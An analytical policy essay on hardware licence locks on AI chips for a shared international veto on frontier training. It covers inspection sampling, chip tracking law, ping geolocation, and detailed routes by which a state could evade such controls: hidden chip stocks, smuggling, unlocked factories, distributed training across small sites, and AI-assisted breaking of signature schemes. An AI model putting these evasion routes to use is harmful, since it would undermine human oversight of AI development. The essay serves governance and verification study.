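For the close examination, inspectors would feed the device large amounts of unusual input, check that it disables itself when they tamper with it, and compare detailed images of the chip with the agreed design. The imaging is expensive, so they might image only part of the sample.

To get a doctored chip through, A would have to alter the production equipment without the overseers noticing, steer the chips to a testing site it controlled and avoid having them picked for the final sample. Aarne and Petrie think even an imperfect version of this system would make the factory a less attractive target than chips already in use. They also suggest publishing the procedures, paying outsiders who find flaws and inviting intelligence agencies to try to cheat. Keeping the procedures secret would achieve little, because the most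 likely attackers are the member states, which would know them anyway.

All of this depends on nobody controlling the random choices, so the blocs could make them jointly. Each would choose a secret number and publish its hash. Once all the hashes were public, the blocs would reveal their numbers and add them together to select the devices. As long as one bloc chose its number at random and kept it secret until the reveal, the others could not steer the result.

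Random allocation protects B and C better against sabotage than against A secretly evading the lock. Suppose A buys 800,000 of the million chips, B buys 100,000, and A gets 1,000 doctored chips past the inspectors. If A wanted the doctored chips to fail on command in B's data centres, only about 100 of them would end up there. But if A wanted chips that ignored the lock, it would receive about 800 without rigging the allocation, because it buys most of the chips.

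### What a sample can catch

If inspectors sample each device with a probability of 1 in 1,000, the chance that they miss all n doctored devices is 0.999^n. The chance that they sample at least one is 1 − 0.999^n, or about 63 per cent for 1,000 doctored devices. Aarne and Petrie give this formula and result in a footnote, but describe 1 − 0.999^n as the probability that none is sampled, which is about 37 per cent for 1,000 doctored devices.

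Inspectors may examine a doctored device without recognising it. The next table adds two invented cases, in which they recognise half or a tenth of the doctored devices they examine.

| Doctored devices | At least one is in the sample | Inspectors find one if they recognise half | Inspectors find one if they recognise a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5 per cent | 4.9 per cent | 1 per cent |
| 1,000 | 63 per cent | 39 per cent | 9.5 per cent |
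| 5,000 | 99.3 per cent | 92 per cent | 39 per cent |

The last two columns are probably too optimistic for large batches, because they are calculated as if each examination were an independent chance to spot the fault. All the doctored devices may share the same fault, such as a random-number generator that is slightly too predictable, and inspectors whose methods cannot detect it in one device will not detect it in 5,000. If there is a 50 per cent chance that their methods can detect that type of fault, the chance of finding it cannot exceed 50 per cent, however many devices they sample.

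Sampling works best against the cheating that matters most for a veto on training. A would need 200,000 doctored chips for its large run, and the sample would include about 200 of them. Sampling is least likely to catch someone who needs only a few chips, for example to steal a model. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of 100 doctored devices, inspectors would have to sample about 3 per cent of all devices, or 30,000 out of a million. If the examination destroyed them, the loss would be about $930 million at $31,000 per chip. Examining the guarantee processors before they are attached to AI chips would be much cheaper, but it would miss changes made during assembly.

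No sample can reveal a weakness in the agreed design, because a chip with that weakness matches the design perfectly.

### The American Chip Security Act

A lock that serves only one state needs hardly any of this assurance. If the United States wants to know where its exported chips are, only the United States has to trust the mechanism. Aarne and Petrie note that a tool for enforcing one country's export controls doesn't have to be internationally trustworthy, though openness about how it works would still be useful.

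The main American proposal, the Chip Security Act, is meant to detect chip smuggling to China. The original version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), would have required location verification on exported chips within 180 days. In June 2026 one of its sponsors offered a looser version as an amendment to the annual defence bill (Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026)). It would give the Commerce Department a year to require a mechanism that reliably shows whether someone has illegally diverted a chip. The mechanism could be an electronic location check, on-site audits, or regular statements from a trusted American company.

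The amendment also states that it does not direct the department to require a kill switch, a geographic lock or any location check that needs new hardware. This is weaker than a ban on such requirements, since it leaves the department's other powers unchanged. The department would also study stronger mechanisms, including ways to prevent unauthorised use of chips, and could require them later.

The amendment also applies none of its requirements to chips inside the United States, whereas the main purpose of a shared veto is to restrict the chips in the leading state.

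The bill was close to passing in early December 2026. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December to attach it and two other chip bills to the defence package. His was the last approval the bills' supporters needed from a congressional leader. Negotiators had not released the final text by 4 December, so details could still differ from the June version.

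The chip industry has opposed the bill in public. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's representatives had privately said the company could implement the tracking, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). NVIDIA did not respond to the magazine's questions about this.

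NVIDIA has since moved some way towards tracking. On 30 November it announced that companies outside the United States that rent out its chips must use Fleet Intelligence, its free monitoring software (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). The software already covered more than 100,000 chips. Three days later NVIDIA's chief executive told the Senate Banking Committee that no company could stop smuggling alone and offered to work with the government (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026).

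The Chinese technology outlet 快科技 (2026), in *英伟达出手！强制海外客户部署GPU定位工具*, pointed out that Fleet Intelligence is neither a locator built into the chip nor a remote shutdown system, which is consistent with Reber's 2025 promise. But a Chinese official who suspected American tracking then could now point to an actual tracking programme.

### Locating a chip by timing its replies

In 2026, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, compared five ways to check a chip's location: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and electronic geolocation. CSET assessed whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and a form of geolocation called ping-based verification met all four criteria. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers, explained the findings to Tavenner in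 the interview *Should We Track AI Chips?*

In ping-based verification, a trusted server sends a message to the chip and times the signed reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within a thousandth of a second, the chip is at most 150 kilometres away. The owner can make the chip look further away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it look closer. This works only if the reply comes from that chip, and a thief who extracted the chip's signing key could answer from a computer near the server while the chip was elsewhere.

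CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. Feldgoise still recommends inspections as a supplement and says that pings have serious limitations. One is their accuracy, which CSET puts at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). However, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the policy research institute IAPS, concludes that a software-only version of the method is feasible and relatively cheap.

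These findings are encouraging for export controls, because even a rough location can show that a chip sold to Malaysia is no longer there. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, almost half as many as the running example covers, though Feldgoise warns that such estimates are very uncertain.

Location checks would help B and C less. They already know that most of the chips are in A, and a ping does not reveal what a chip is doing. The checks could help them notice if A moved chips to a secret site, but a chip that stops replying may also have failed or lost its connection. To get a precise location, they would need servers near A's data centres, on A's territory. If A or its chip maker ran those servers instead, B and C would have to trust A's measurements.

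### Whether tracking by one state helps or harms

A shared veto would need secure chip identities, reliable records and routine inspections, and the Chip Security Act would give companies practice with all three. The June amendment would also let the Commerce Department record the location and user of every exported chip it covers. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, argues that the department should be required to keep these records, partly because they could later help to verify a treaty. But she also points out that the bill provides for "periodic" audits and does not require them to be random, so a smuggler might have time to move chips before inspectors arrive. Inspectors for a shared veto would have to choose their sites and dates unpredictably.

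The records would also leave out chips in American data centres, because they would cover only exported ones. Rivals would most want to count the omitted chips if the United States were the leader.

The political effect may well be negative. In the H20 dispute, China's regulator used a mere proposal for tracking as grounds for suspicion. When Congress moved to add the three chip bills to the defence package in July 2026, Beijing called them a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The American think tank CSIS asks in *The Architecture of AI Leadership* whether controls built into chips would preserve global trust in American technology. If buyers come to see any security feature as an American tool, they have more reason to switch to chips made elsewhere. Those chips would carry no shared lock unless their makers agreed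 to add one.

Tracking by one state probably makes a shared veto easier to build but harder to negotiate. The United States could make negotiation less difficult by publishing the tracking code, letting other governments run some of the servers and applying the same checks to chips at home. Concern about smuggling gives it no reason to check chips in American data centres, because those chips have not been smuggled abroad. It would have to accept these checks for the sake of a later agreement, before any rival had offered anything in return.

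## Covering chips and training outside the lock

Even a lock that all three blocs trust restricts only the chips that contain it. A could use unlocked compute, meaning AI chips with no licence mechanism, whether or not B and C sign. It could keep chips from before the agreement, divert newer ones and report them missing, make its own without the lock, or spread a training run over many small sites that nobody notices.

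If the agreement began today, about 95 per cent of the world's frontier AI chips would be outside it. If A was willing to wait, it would also need far fewer than 200,000 unlocked chips. That many chips could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in 17 days, but about 9,000 could finish it in a year. The largest training run that Epoch AI listed in mid-2026, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, would take about 45,000 chips running for a year.

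### Counting the older chips

Aarne and Petrie expect the blocs to begin with a census of existing chips, using the makers' sales records and any government registries. A few multinational companies own most AI chips and keep them in a limited number of large data centres, so the blocs could probably find most of them fairly easily. Scher and colleagues give a possible timetable in which states would declare data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days, and those with more than 10,000 in the next 30. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, whatever chips supply it.) However, a staged census gives states more time to hide chips.

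Aarne and Petrie propose that, after the census, a registry should track chips, data centres, chip factories and the machines inside those factories, with random inspections of each. Inspectors would check that owners still had their chips and had not assembled them into a large unregistered cluster. The makers could recall some of the older chips and fit them with a lock. The weak point is that A's government could press companies in A to falsify their records.

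Public data suggest what a census might miss. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but located the buildings for only 15 per cent, partly because it looked only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for, as many as the whole agreement covers in the running example. Counts for a single rival are no more certain. In *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, ChinaTalk gives its own estimate for China and hopes that the US government secretly keeps a credible one.

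The blocs would then have to search for undeclared sites. Koopmanschap and Barten worked out what such sites look like from outside at three sizes. The table's last column adds how long each would need for a 10^26 FLOP run at the efficiency assumed earlier.

| Chips at the site | Power | What is visible from outside | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are unusual on such a small building | 11 months |
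| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | 9 years |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 91 years |

One estimate is that satellites can still reveal most sites with 10,000 chips, but that detection becomes much harder below that. The evidence for this limit is thin because it comes from one image classifier, which found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Electricity records are of limited help because a steady load of 10 megawatts could also come from a cryptocurrency mine, a paper mill or a large hospital campus.

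These limits also assume that nobody is hiding the site. If A is hiding it, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a secret site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Repeating the largest listed run in a year would take 45,000. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that satellites would struggle to find data centres that are under water or kept very secret. It suggests checking the records of companies that supply other specialised data-centre parts, and inspecting known data centres for hidden rooms.

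Military sites are especially hard to cover. In *The Closing Window*, a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) points out that states may have many AI chips in secret military data centres and refuse to include them in a census. They might also stockpile chips before an agreement begins. Even if A counted its own chips honestly, B and C would need some way to confirm the count without entering those sites.

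Intelligence agencies could fill part of this gap. Aarne and Petrie expect them to look for front companies, unexplained new buildings and AI researchers who suddenly change their behaviour. Barnett adds that few people can advance frontier AI, so a government would struggle to recruit the best of them for a secret project unnoticed. Watching recruitment would no longer help if AI systems did the research instead.

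Gaming chips are a smaller worry. NVIDIA's best gaming chips are not much weaker than its data-centre chips, but Aarne and Petrie would probably exempt them. They doubt that enough exist for a large secret cluster, and a buyer who collected more of them would be easier to notice.

Using a hidden stock of older chips is the fastest of the four routes, because A could start as soon as B and C stopped signing. B and C would have to find the stock before A became dominant, while they could still insist on inspections.

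### Chips that go missing

A locked chip that disappears still stops when its licence runs out, unless A defeats the lock. Aarne and Petrie suggest refusing licences to any chip that its owner reports missing. This works only with licences issued for a specific chip, such as Petrie's numbered ones. If the missing chip has no lock, it keeps working for as long as somebody can maintain it.

The smuggling of NVIDIA chips into China shows how many chips can disappear despite export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combines two methods. The first adds up the publicly alleged cases, which come to almost 300,000, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling. The second multiplies the number of sellers on China's grey market by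 the amount each probably sells. Their medians were about 530,000 and 700,000 respectively. These are reassuringly close, but the first method depends on a guess that investigators detect between 10 and 80 per cent of the smuggling.

Epoch AI's median estimate of the chips smuggled in 2025 alone is 480,000 H100-equivalents. At that rate, smugglers could move the equivalent of A's 200,000-chip cluster in five months. Discovery can take longer than that. In the largest case, American officials stopped shipments to a company long before prosecutors made the allegations public. In another, Bloomberg reported that the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA chips. NVIDIA had catalogued about 86,000 of them at the company's sites, and nobody has proved in court where the others went.

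Part of the reason is that an exported chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, as Jacob Feldgoise explains in his interview with Tavenner. A would have an easier task than these smugglers because it controls its own police, customs and company records, and most of the chips are already on its territory.

A would still need an innocent explanation for its missing chips, and Aarne and Petrie note that it would have one only if some chips really do get lost. If 1 per cent of a million registered chips disappeared without explanation each year, A could hide 10,000 a year among the apparent losses, enough for a site at the edge of what satellites can detect. Owners could lower the rate of unexplained losses by sending failed chips to a trusted facility for destruction. Chips could also log every period without power, and inspectors could query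 those periods.

### Making chips without the lock

The blocs could track new chips much more easily than old ones, because so few factories can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that no state can currently hide a factory for frontier AI chips, since it would be too large and complex, and they expect this to hold for some years. According to Ansari, methods for monitoring the construction of new factories are already well developed, and satellite images and electricity use can show whether an existing one has shut down. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds that a secret project could also be detected through its payments for materials and equipment, and through its need for some of the hundreds to thousands of experts who can contribute to frontier AI or chipmaking.

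A state with its own chip industry, however, can openly tell its factories to leave out the lock, and nothing in the chips already sold can prevent this. Aarne and Petrie expect such a state to leave the arrangement gradually, because its locked chips stop working when their licences expire and it can replace them only as fast as its factories can make new ones.

Suppose A's factories turn out 20,000 unlocked chips a month. A would need ten months to rebuild its 200,000-chip cluster, but if it used each month's chips as they arrived, it could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in a little over three months. A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), but A could avoid that delay by installing the new chips where the locked ones had been. Removing a lock from deep inside the chip's circuitry would take longer than leaving out a modified network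 card, though A could prepare the new design in advance. B and C would therefore have months, perhaps a year, to react, and would have to use means other than the lock.

Aarne and Petrie suggest in a footnote that states could deliberately spread the supply chain so that no state or bloc could make chips alone. If B made the lithography machines and C made the memory, A would lose access to both by leaving. They note that no state has a complete supply chain for frontier chips even now.

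But the leading firms in today's supply chain are Dutch, Taiwanese, South Korean and American, and all of these places could belong to one bloc. If A were that bloc, B and C would control no essential step until A gave one up. A could also stockpile parts before leaving. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* describes how Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, relied on a stock of unfinished chips from TSMC to keep up its output through 2024 and 2025. SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to make far fewer chips without that stock.

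Spreading the chip supply chain across blocs could also make it harder to monitor. Barnett points out that inspectors can track new chips only because production is so concentrated. It would be best to give each bloc different steps while keeping each step in a few places. If every bloc built a complete chain, inspectors would have more factories to watch and each bloc could leave the arrangement on its own.

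China is developing its own chip industry but remains well behind. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Huawei reportedly made 200,000 Ascend 910B chips in 2024, while China legally imported about a million NVIDIA chips that year. SemiAnalysis expected that manufacturing capacity at SMIC, China's main chip manufacturer, would stop limiting Huawei's output. But in July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten still listed only three makers of high-bandwidth memory, none of them Chinese, and no alternative to TSMC's advanced packaging at a similar scale. Epoch AI's smuggling report implies that legal imports and domestic production together had given China about 1.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, roughly 5 per cent of the world's total. McGuire argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that Huawei cannot catch up with NVIDIA.

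China might not have to catch up in chipmaking to escape a lock, because a state that is far behind can still make enough chips for one frontier run. An Ascend 910B has about a third of an H100's computing power, so 200,000 of them provide as much as around 65,000 H100s. On paper, that is more than enough to repeat the largest listed training run within a year. In practice, Huawei's software and the reliability of its chips would probably lower the figure, and much of its output depended on TSMC.

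AI-assisted chip design would probably change less here than it seems. Google has used machine learning for several years to arrange components on its AI chips, and better tools could help a state with few experienced designers. But A already has a good design and only has to remove the lock. With a better design, a state without advanced factories would get more from each wafer, but it would still lack the lithography machines and the memory. AI that improved manufacturing would matter more. Barnett thinks a method that needs no massive factories is speculative and unlikely soon, and notes that new chipmaking processes have historically taken decades to mature.

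### Training across many small sites

Chips in a data centre normally exchange data at every step of training, which requires very fast connections. In a family of methods called DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps. The sites then compress the changes to their copies, send them to one another over the internet and average them. This cuts the traffic so much that a developer could avoid building a large data centre.

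In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), simulated how far an evader could get this way. The evader never puts more than 16 H100-equivalents at one site, the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. The sites have ordinary internet connections of 100 megabits a second, and the evader has about two years. The simulator reduces the useful computation to account for copies of the model drifting apart, compressed messages and the averaging of many copies. It then adjusts separately for model size, because small sites can hold only small models, which gain less and less from extra training.

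| Computation in FLOP | Sites | Hardware cost | Computation a well-proportioned run would need for the same quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 3.8 × 10^25 | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 10^26 | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

The setup in the first row breaks the draft treaty's ban with two sites and less than $2 million, so the site limit is too loose for a ban at that level.

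Rahman also concludes that distributed training can match current frontier models, but the last row does not support this. In that row, the evader spends $3.8 billion on a model that a normal data centre could equal with a fifth of the computation, which is about 4 per cent of the largest listed run. Rahman considers the adjustment too harsh for moderately overtrained models, but this one has about 50 times the usual amount of training for its size. The larger figures are also extrapolations, since the largest real run of this kind, Covenant-72B, took 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, and the simulator's penalties come from experiments with at most 16 copies.

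A state would have little reason to use such tiny sites anyway. The last row needs about 75,000 chips for two years, whereas 4,500 chips in one hidden building could do the same computation in that time. A would probably choose something in between, such as ten sites of 1,000 chips, each of which could pass for a hospital on a satellite image. With private fibre-optic links and no losses, they would finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in 11 months, or in under two years if they wasted half their work. Rahman's results support this, since faster connections more than halve the cost of reaching 10^25 FLOP and larger sites avoid much of the loss in runs above that size.

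Rahman rates none of the possible countermeasures as highly effective against a state. Monitoring internet traffic does worst, because a run above 10^25 FLOP can use less than 40 megabits a second per site, and the data would be encrypted. Three measures reach a medium rating:

- a chip registry with location checks
- inspections at short notice, like those the United States and Russia agreed to for their nuclear forces
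- a limit on each site's memory as well as its computing power

The memory limit would close a loophole in the draft treaty. Fifty older A100 chips stay below the treaty's limit on computing power but have three times the memory of 16 H100s, so they can hold a much larger model. Rahman estimates that a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes would raise the cost of a 10^25 FLOP run by about half and require about five times as many sites for the same quality. More sites also mean more staff who might reveal the run. Whistleblower rewards encourage them to do so, but Rahman expects these rewards to work poorly against states, because one government cannot easily reach or protect informants in another country.

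### How quickly the need for chips falls

So far, the number of chips A needs has stayed fixed. In reality it falls each year, as developers find better algorithms and data that produce the same ability with less computation. Suppose A's unlocked compute is a fraction f of what today's frontier model needs, and that training becomes g times more efficient each year. After t years, the need has fallen to 1/g^t of its original level. A can train the model once this equals f, which takes

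t = ln(1/f) / ln(g) years.

| Efficiency gain per year (g) | f = 10 per cent | f = 1 per cent | f = 0.1 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.3 years | 6.6 years | 10 years |
| 3 | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 10 | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
| 13 | 0.9 years | 1.8 years | 2.7 years |
| 50 | 0.6 years | 1.2 years | 1.8 years |

For the largest listed run, 1 per cent is only 450 chips working for a year. With 10,000 hidden chips, f would be about 22 per cent, and A would close the gap in eight months at g = 10 or 16 months at g = 3. If A also had to repeat all the experiments behind the model, it might need ten times as much computation, since final runs are only about a tenth of some companies' research spending. Closing the gap would then take about 20 months at g = 10 or three and a half years at g = 3. These figures assume that A gets no more unlocked chips.

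The result depends heavily on g, which nobody knows well. The value of 3 comes from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which found in 2024 that the computation needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months. Much higher figures often describe the price of using a finished model. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), that price has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test, but the drop also reflects cheaper hardware, pricing decisions and extra training that makes models cheaper to run. For one science test, better algorithms accounted for only about a 3.2-fold drop. A value of 13 taken from prices would therefore overstate how quickly the computation needed for training falls.

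Newer estimates for training are nevertheless higher than 3. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found a median of about 10 by looking for models that reached the same ability with less computation. Individual results ranged from 2 to 400, however, and the paper calls the method quite unreliable. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) also gives a best guess of 10, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50. Unlike most earlier estimates, this one is meant to include training after pretraining. At g = 10, a state with 1 per cent of the necessary compute would close the gap in two years.

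The rate could be higher for A. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least computation any model has used so far to reach each level of ability, and finds that this amount halves every two months. The models that set these records often come from developers following a known path. A would also be following one if it built a model on locked chips and then retrained it outside the lock, because it would know the method and could use the first model's output as training data.

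Progress may also have sped up this year. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines how well OpenAI's models predict unseen text from the company's own code. The error measure has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Larger training runs also reduce the error, so g is not necessarily seven times higher. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, offers the more ordinary explanation that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once.

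### Whether large locked clusters stay ahead

Aarne and Petrie reply to the argument from falling needs that advances which help a small cluster usually help a large one too, so whoever has the most computing power should still have the best models. That party could use them to defend against the weaker models that others can train. On this view, an agreement only has to govern the moving frontier and can let older abilities spread.

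There is evidence that better algorithms help large clusters more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older type of network. The transformer was about 6 times more efficient in runs of 10^15 FLOP and 26 times more efficient at 3 × 10^16. If this pattern holds, A's hidden cluster would improve more slowly than the table suggests. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, far below a frontier run, and did not cover gains from better data, which Epoch AI thinks explain much of recent progress.

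The reply fails if a fixed level of ability is enough for dominance. Suppose a model at that level could do AI research without human help, or find a way through B's and C's military defences. Once A had trained it on unlocked chips, it would not matter much that a locked cluster could train something better. Barnett thinks models that automate AI research are especially hard to contain, because they could drive rapid progress just by running.

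If such a model already exists, A does not have to train it again. Barnett notes that the weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, that a few chips can run a model that took 10,000 or more to train, and that a state may be unable to prove it has deleted every copy. B and C would therefore have to make sure the weights never left the locked chips unencrypted.

The reply also holds only if the large locked clusters keep running. Under a 3-of-3 rule, A can respond to a refusal by withholding its own signature, which stops B's and C's locked chips too. Whichever bloc had the most unlocked compute would then have the advantage. B and C would want the right to license their own chips once A had left, but A would probably not agree to this without a clear definition of leaving.

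Slowing research would gain more time than finding a few more chips. At g = 10, if B and C cut A's unlocked compute from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, they gain one year. If they instead reduced g to 1.5, the rate Rahman assumes under the draft treaty's limits on research, the gap at 1 per cent would take over 11 years to close. Barnett thinks any restraint that has to last more than a few months needs some restrictions on research. Such restrictions would be hard to verify, since inspectors would have to interview researchers and might never see a secret military programme. They would also be hard to combine with an agreement meant to let A keep developing AI and share the results.

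## Testing the lock against a state with superior AI

A would not need hidden chips or new factories if it could break the lock on the chips it already has. The earlier estimates of the effort required assumed human attackers, such as 1,000 specialists spending a year looking for a mistake in the code that checks licences. By the time A is dominant, its AI systems may do this work better than any specialist.

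AI mainly makes discoveries easier, so it would help A most where one discovery works on every chip, such as a way to forge signatures or a flaw in the code. It would help less with enclosures, because A has to break into each one separately.

| Layer | What one success gives A | How the blocs could repair chips already in use |
|---|---|---|
| Signature algorithm in firmware | Every chip that relies on it | With an update, if they install it before A can forge signatures |
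| Signature algorithm in the circuit | Every security block that uses it | They have to replace the chips |
| Code that checks licences | Every chip running that version | With an update, which A must also sign under a 3-of-3 rule |
| Enclosure | One chip or one rack | They have to replace the enclosure or the chip |
| Keys and the people who hold them | Every chip that accepts the stolen keys | With new keys, unless the old ones are permanent |

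### AI attacks on signature algorithms

Nobody has proved that the signature schemes in common use are secure. *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (Hurst, 2026) explains that for many schemes, researchers can prove that an efficient attack would also efficiently solve a particular mathematical problem. Nobody knows how hard that problem is. Cryptographers trust a scheme mostly because many people have tried and failed to break it, but AI can now try much harder.

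HAWK, a candidate for a US standard for quantum-resistant digital signatures, had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack that halves HAWK's effective key size. The company's Claude Mythos Preview model found, developed and checked the attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The researcher working with the model was not an expert in this branch of cryptography and mainly helped organise the project.

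Experts had expected an attack on the smallest version of HAWK to take about 2^64 steps. The new attack takes about 2^38, or 67 million times fewer. Larger versions are still impractical to break, but HAWK would need keys twice as long to be as secure as it was before, which removes much of its appeal. Its designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

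HAWK was not in use, so its failure harmed nobody. But if the blocs had built the smallest version of HAWK into their chips, A could now work out their private keys and sign its own licences. Anthropic adds that a year earlier, language models could not break even the most basic ciphers.

AI has also found weaknesses in widely used cryptography. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found flaws in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithm and withheld their methods. They wrote that the flaws are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer post-quantum standards, which NIST chose to withstand quantum computers.

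The main version of Petrie's security blocks checks elliptic-curve signatures, which are older than those standards. It is not publicly known whether the new findings affect them. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026) examined a list of algorithms that America's National Security Agency (NSA) had told operators to look for. He concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than experts had believed. Hurst read the same list with less confidence, because the NSA had already preferred larger curves in its earlier guidance. The agencies have confirmed neither reading, so Petrie's signatures may still be secure.

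B and C could be left guessing in the same way. The two companies reported their findings to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. If a company in A found a weakness in the lock's signatures, A's government would probably hear of it first and could keep it secret. If the lock used the same algorithms as A's banks and armed forces, B and C would have a better chance of finding out, because A would have to replace those algorithms in its own systems, and a change that large is hard to hide.

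### Signatures that rest on different mathematics

The obvious response is to use post-quantum signatures such as ML-DSA, which relies on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In November 2026, Anthropic shared a new quantum attack on the type of lattice that ML-DSA uses. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that breaking even the smallest version of ML-DSA this way would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, which no machine could ever perform.

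The attack becomes efficient only for enormous lattice structures, and the standards use fixed sizes of 256, 512 or 1024 (Ryan, 2026, *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*). NIST (2026) also remains confident in its standards. But the review group expects somebody to improve the attack soon, and Anthropic is "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics over the long run (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). The security expert Schneier was surprised by the NSA's call for a faster switch, because the new algorithms are all relatively young (Schneier, 2026, *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*).

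For a lock, hash-based signatures may be a safer choice. Their security relies only on the difficulty of reversing a hash or finding two messages with the same hash. Stern (2026) lists two such schemes, LMS and XMSS, among those approved for signing firmware in American national security systems. Each key can sign only a limited number of times, and a signer who uses the same part of it twice may let an attacker forge signatures. The schemes are therefore awkward for issuing 23,000 licences a second, but they would suit the batches described earlier. At two batches a day, each bloc would sign 3,650 times in five years, and one standard key size allows 32,768 signatures. The blocs would need to be careful with backups, because a bloc that restored an old copy of its key might reuse a part it had already signed with.

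Hash-based signatures could survive even if AI broke much of today's cryptography. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green mentions "Minicrypt", a hypothetical world in which some functions are hard to reverse but public-key encryption is impossible. Hash-based signatures would still work there because they need only functions that are hard to reverse. B and C could keep licensing chips, but the encrypted links that enforce limits on clusters would need a different way to share keys.

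A chip can mix the kinds of security block described earlier with others that use a cipher and a shared secret key, so the blocs don't have to rely on one algorithm. Suppose a chip has 10,000 blocks, split equally among those based on elliptic curves, lattices, hashes and shared secrets. If A learns to forge elliptic-curve signatures, it can unlock 2,500 blocks, but the other 7,500 still stop the chip.

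This works because the chip requires every kind of licence. A chip that accepted either an old signature or a new one would be only as strong as the weaker of the two. Hurst describes the same problem on the internet, where a computer that trusts a new certificate authority is still exposed if it also trusts an old one whose signatures an attacker can forge.

### Why a circuit cannot change its algorithm

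A security block's algorithm is a fixed arrangement of transistors and wires, so an update can't overwrite it the way it can overwrite a program stored in memory. In Petrie's main design, the public keys are part of that arrangement too. The factory prints the arrangement onto the chip with patterned masks, and nobody can print the chip again after it leaves the factory. To change the algorithm, the blocs would have to design new masks, make new chips and persuade A to install them.

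This protects the lock against tampering, but the blocs give up the ability to recover if an algorithm is broken. Mixing different kinds of block reduces the harm but does not restore that ability.

Firmware is easier to change, but every update needs a signature too. If A can already forge that signature, it can install its own firmware, so the blocs have to switch algorithms before an attack becomes practical. The first check a chip runs at startup is also usually permanent. Hurst suggests that buyers ask suppliers how to change the algorithm a device uses to verify its firmware, since doing so may require replacing the whole board. The NSA's advisory tells operators to identify equipment they cannot update.

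Replacing cryptography takes a long time, even when the system allows it. The White House's *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) gives American agencies until the end of 2030 to remove as much of the risk from quantum computers as feasible. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish in the first half of 2027, but they control their own systems and do not need a rival's consent.

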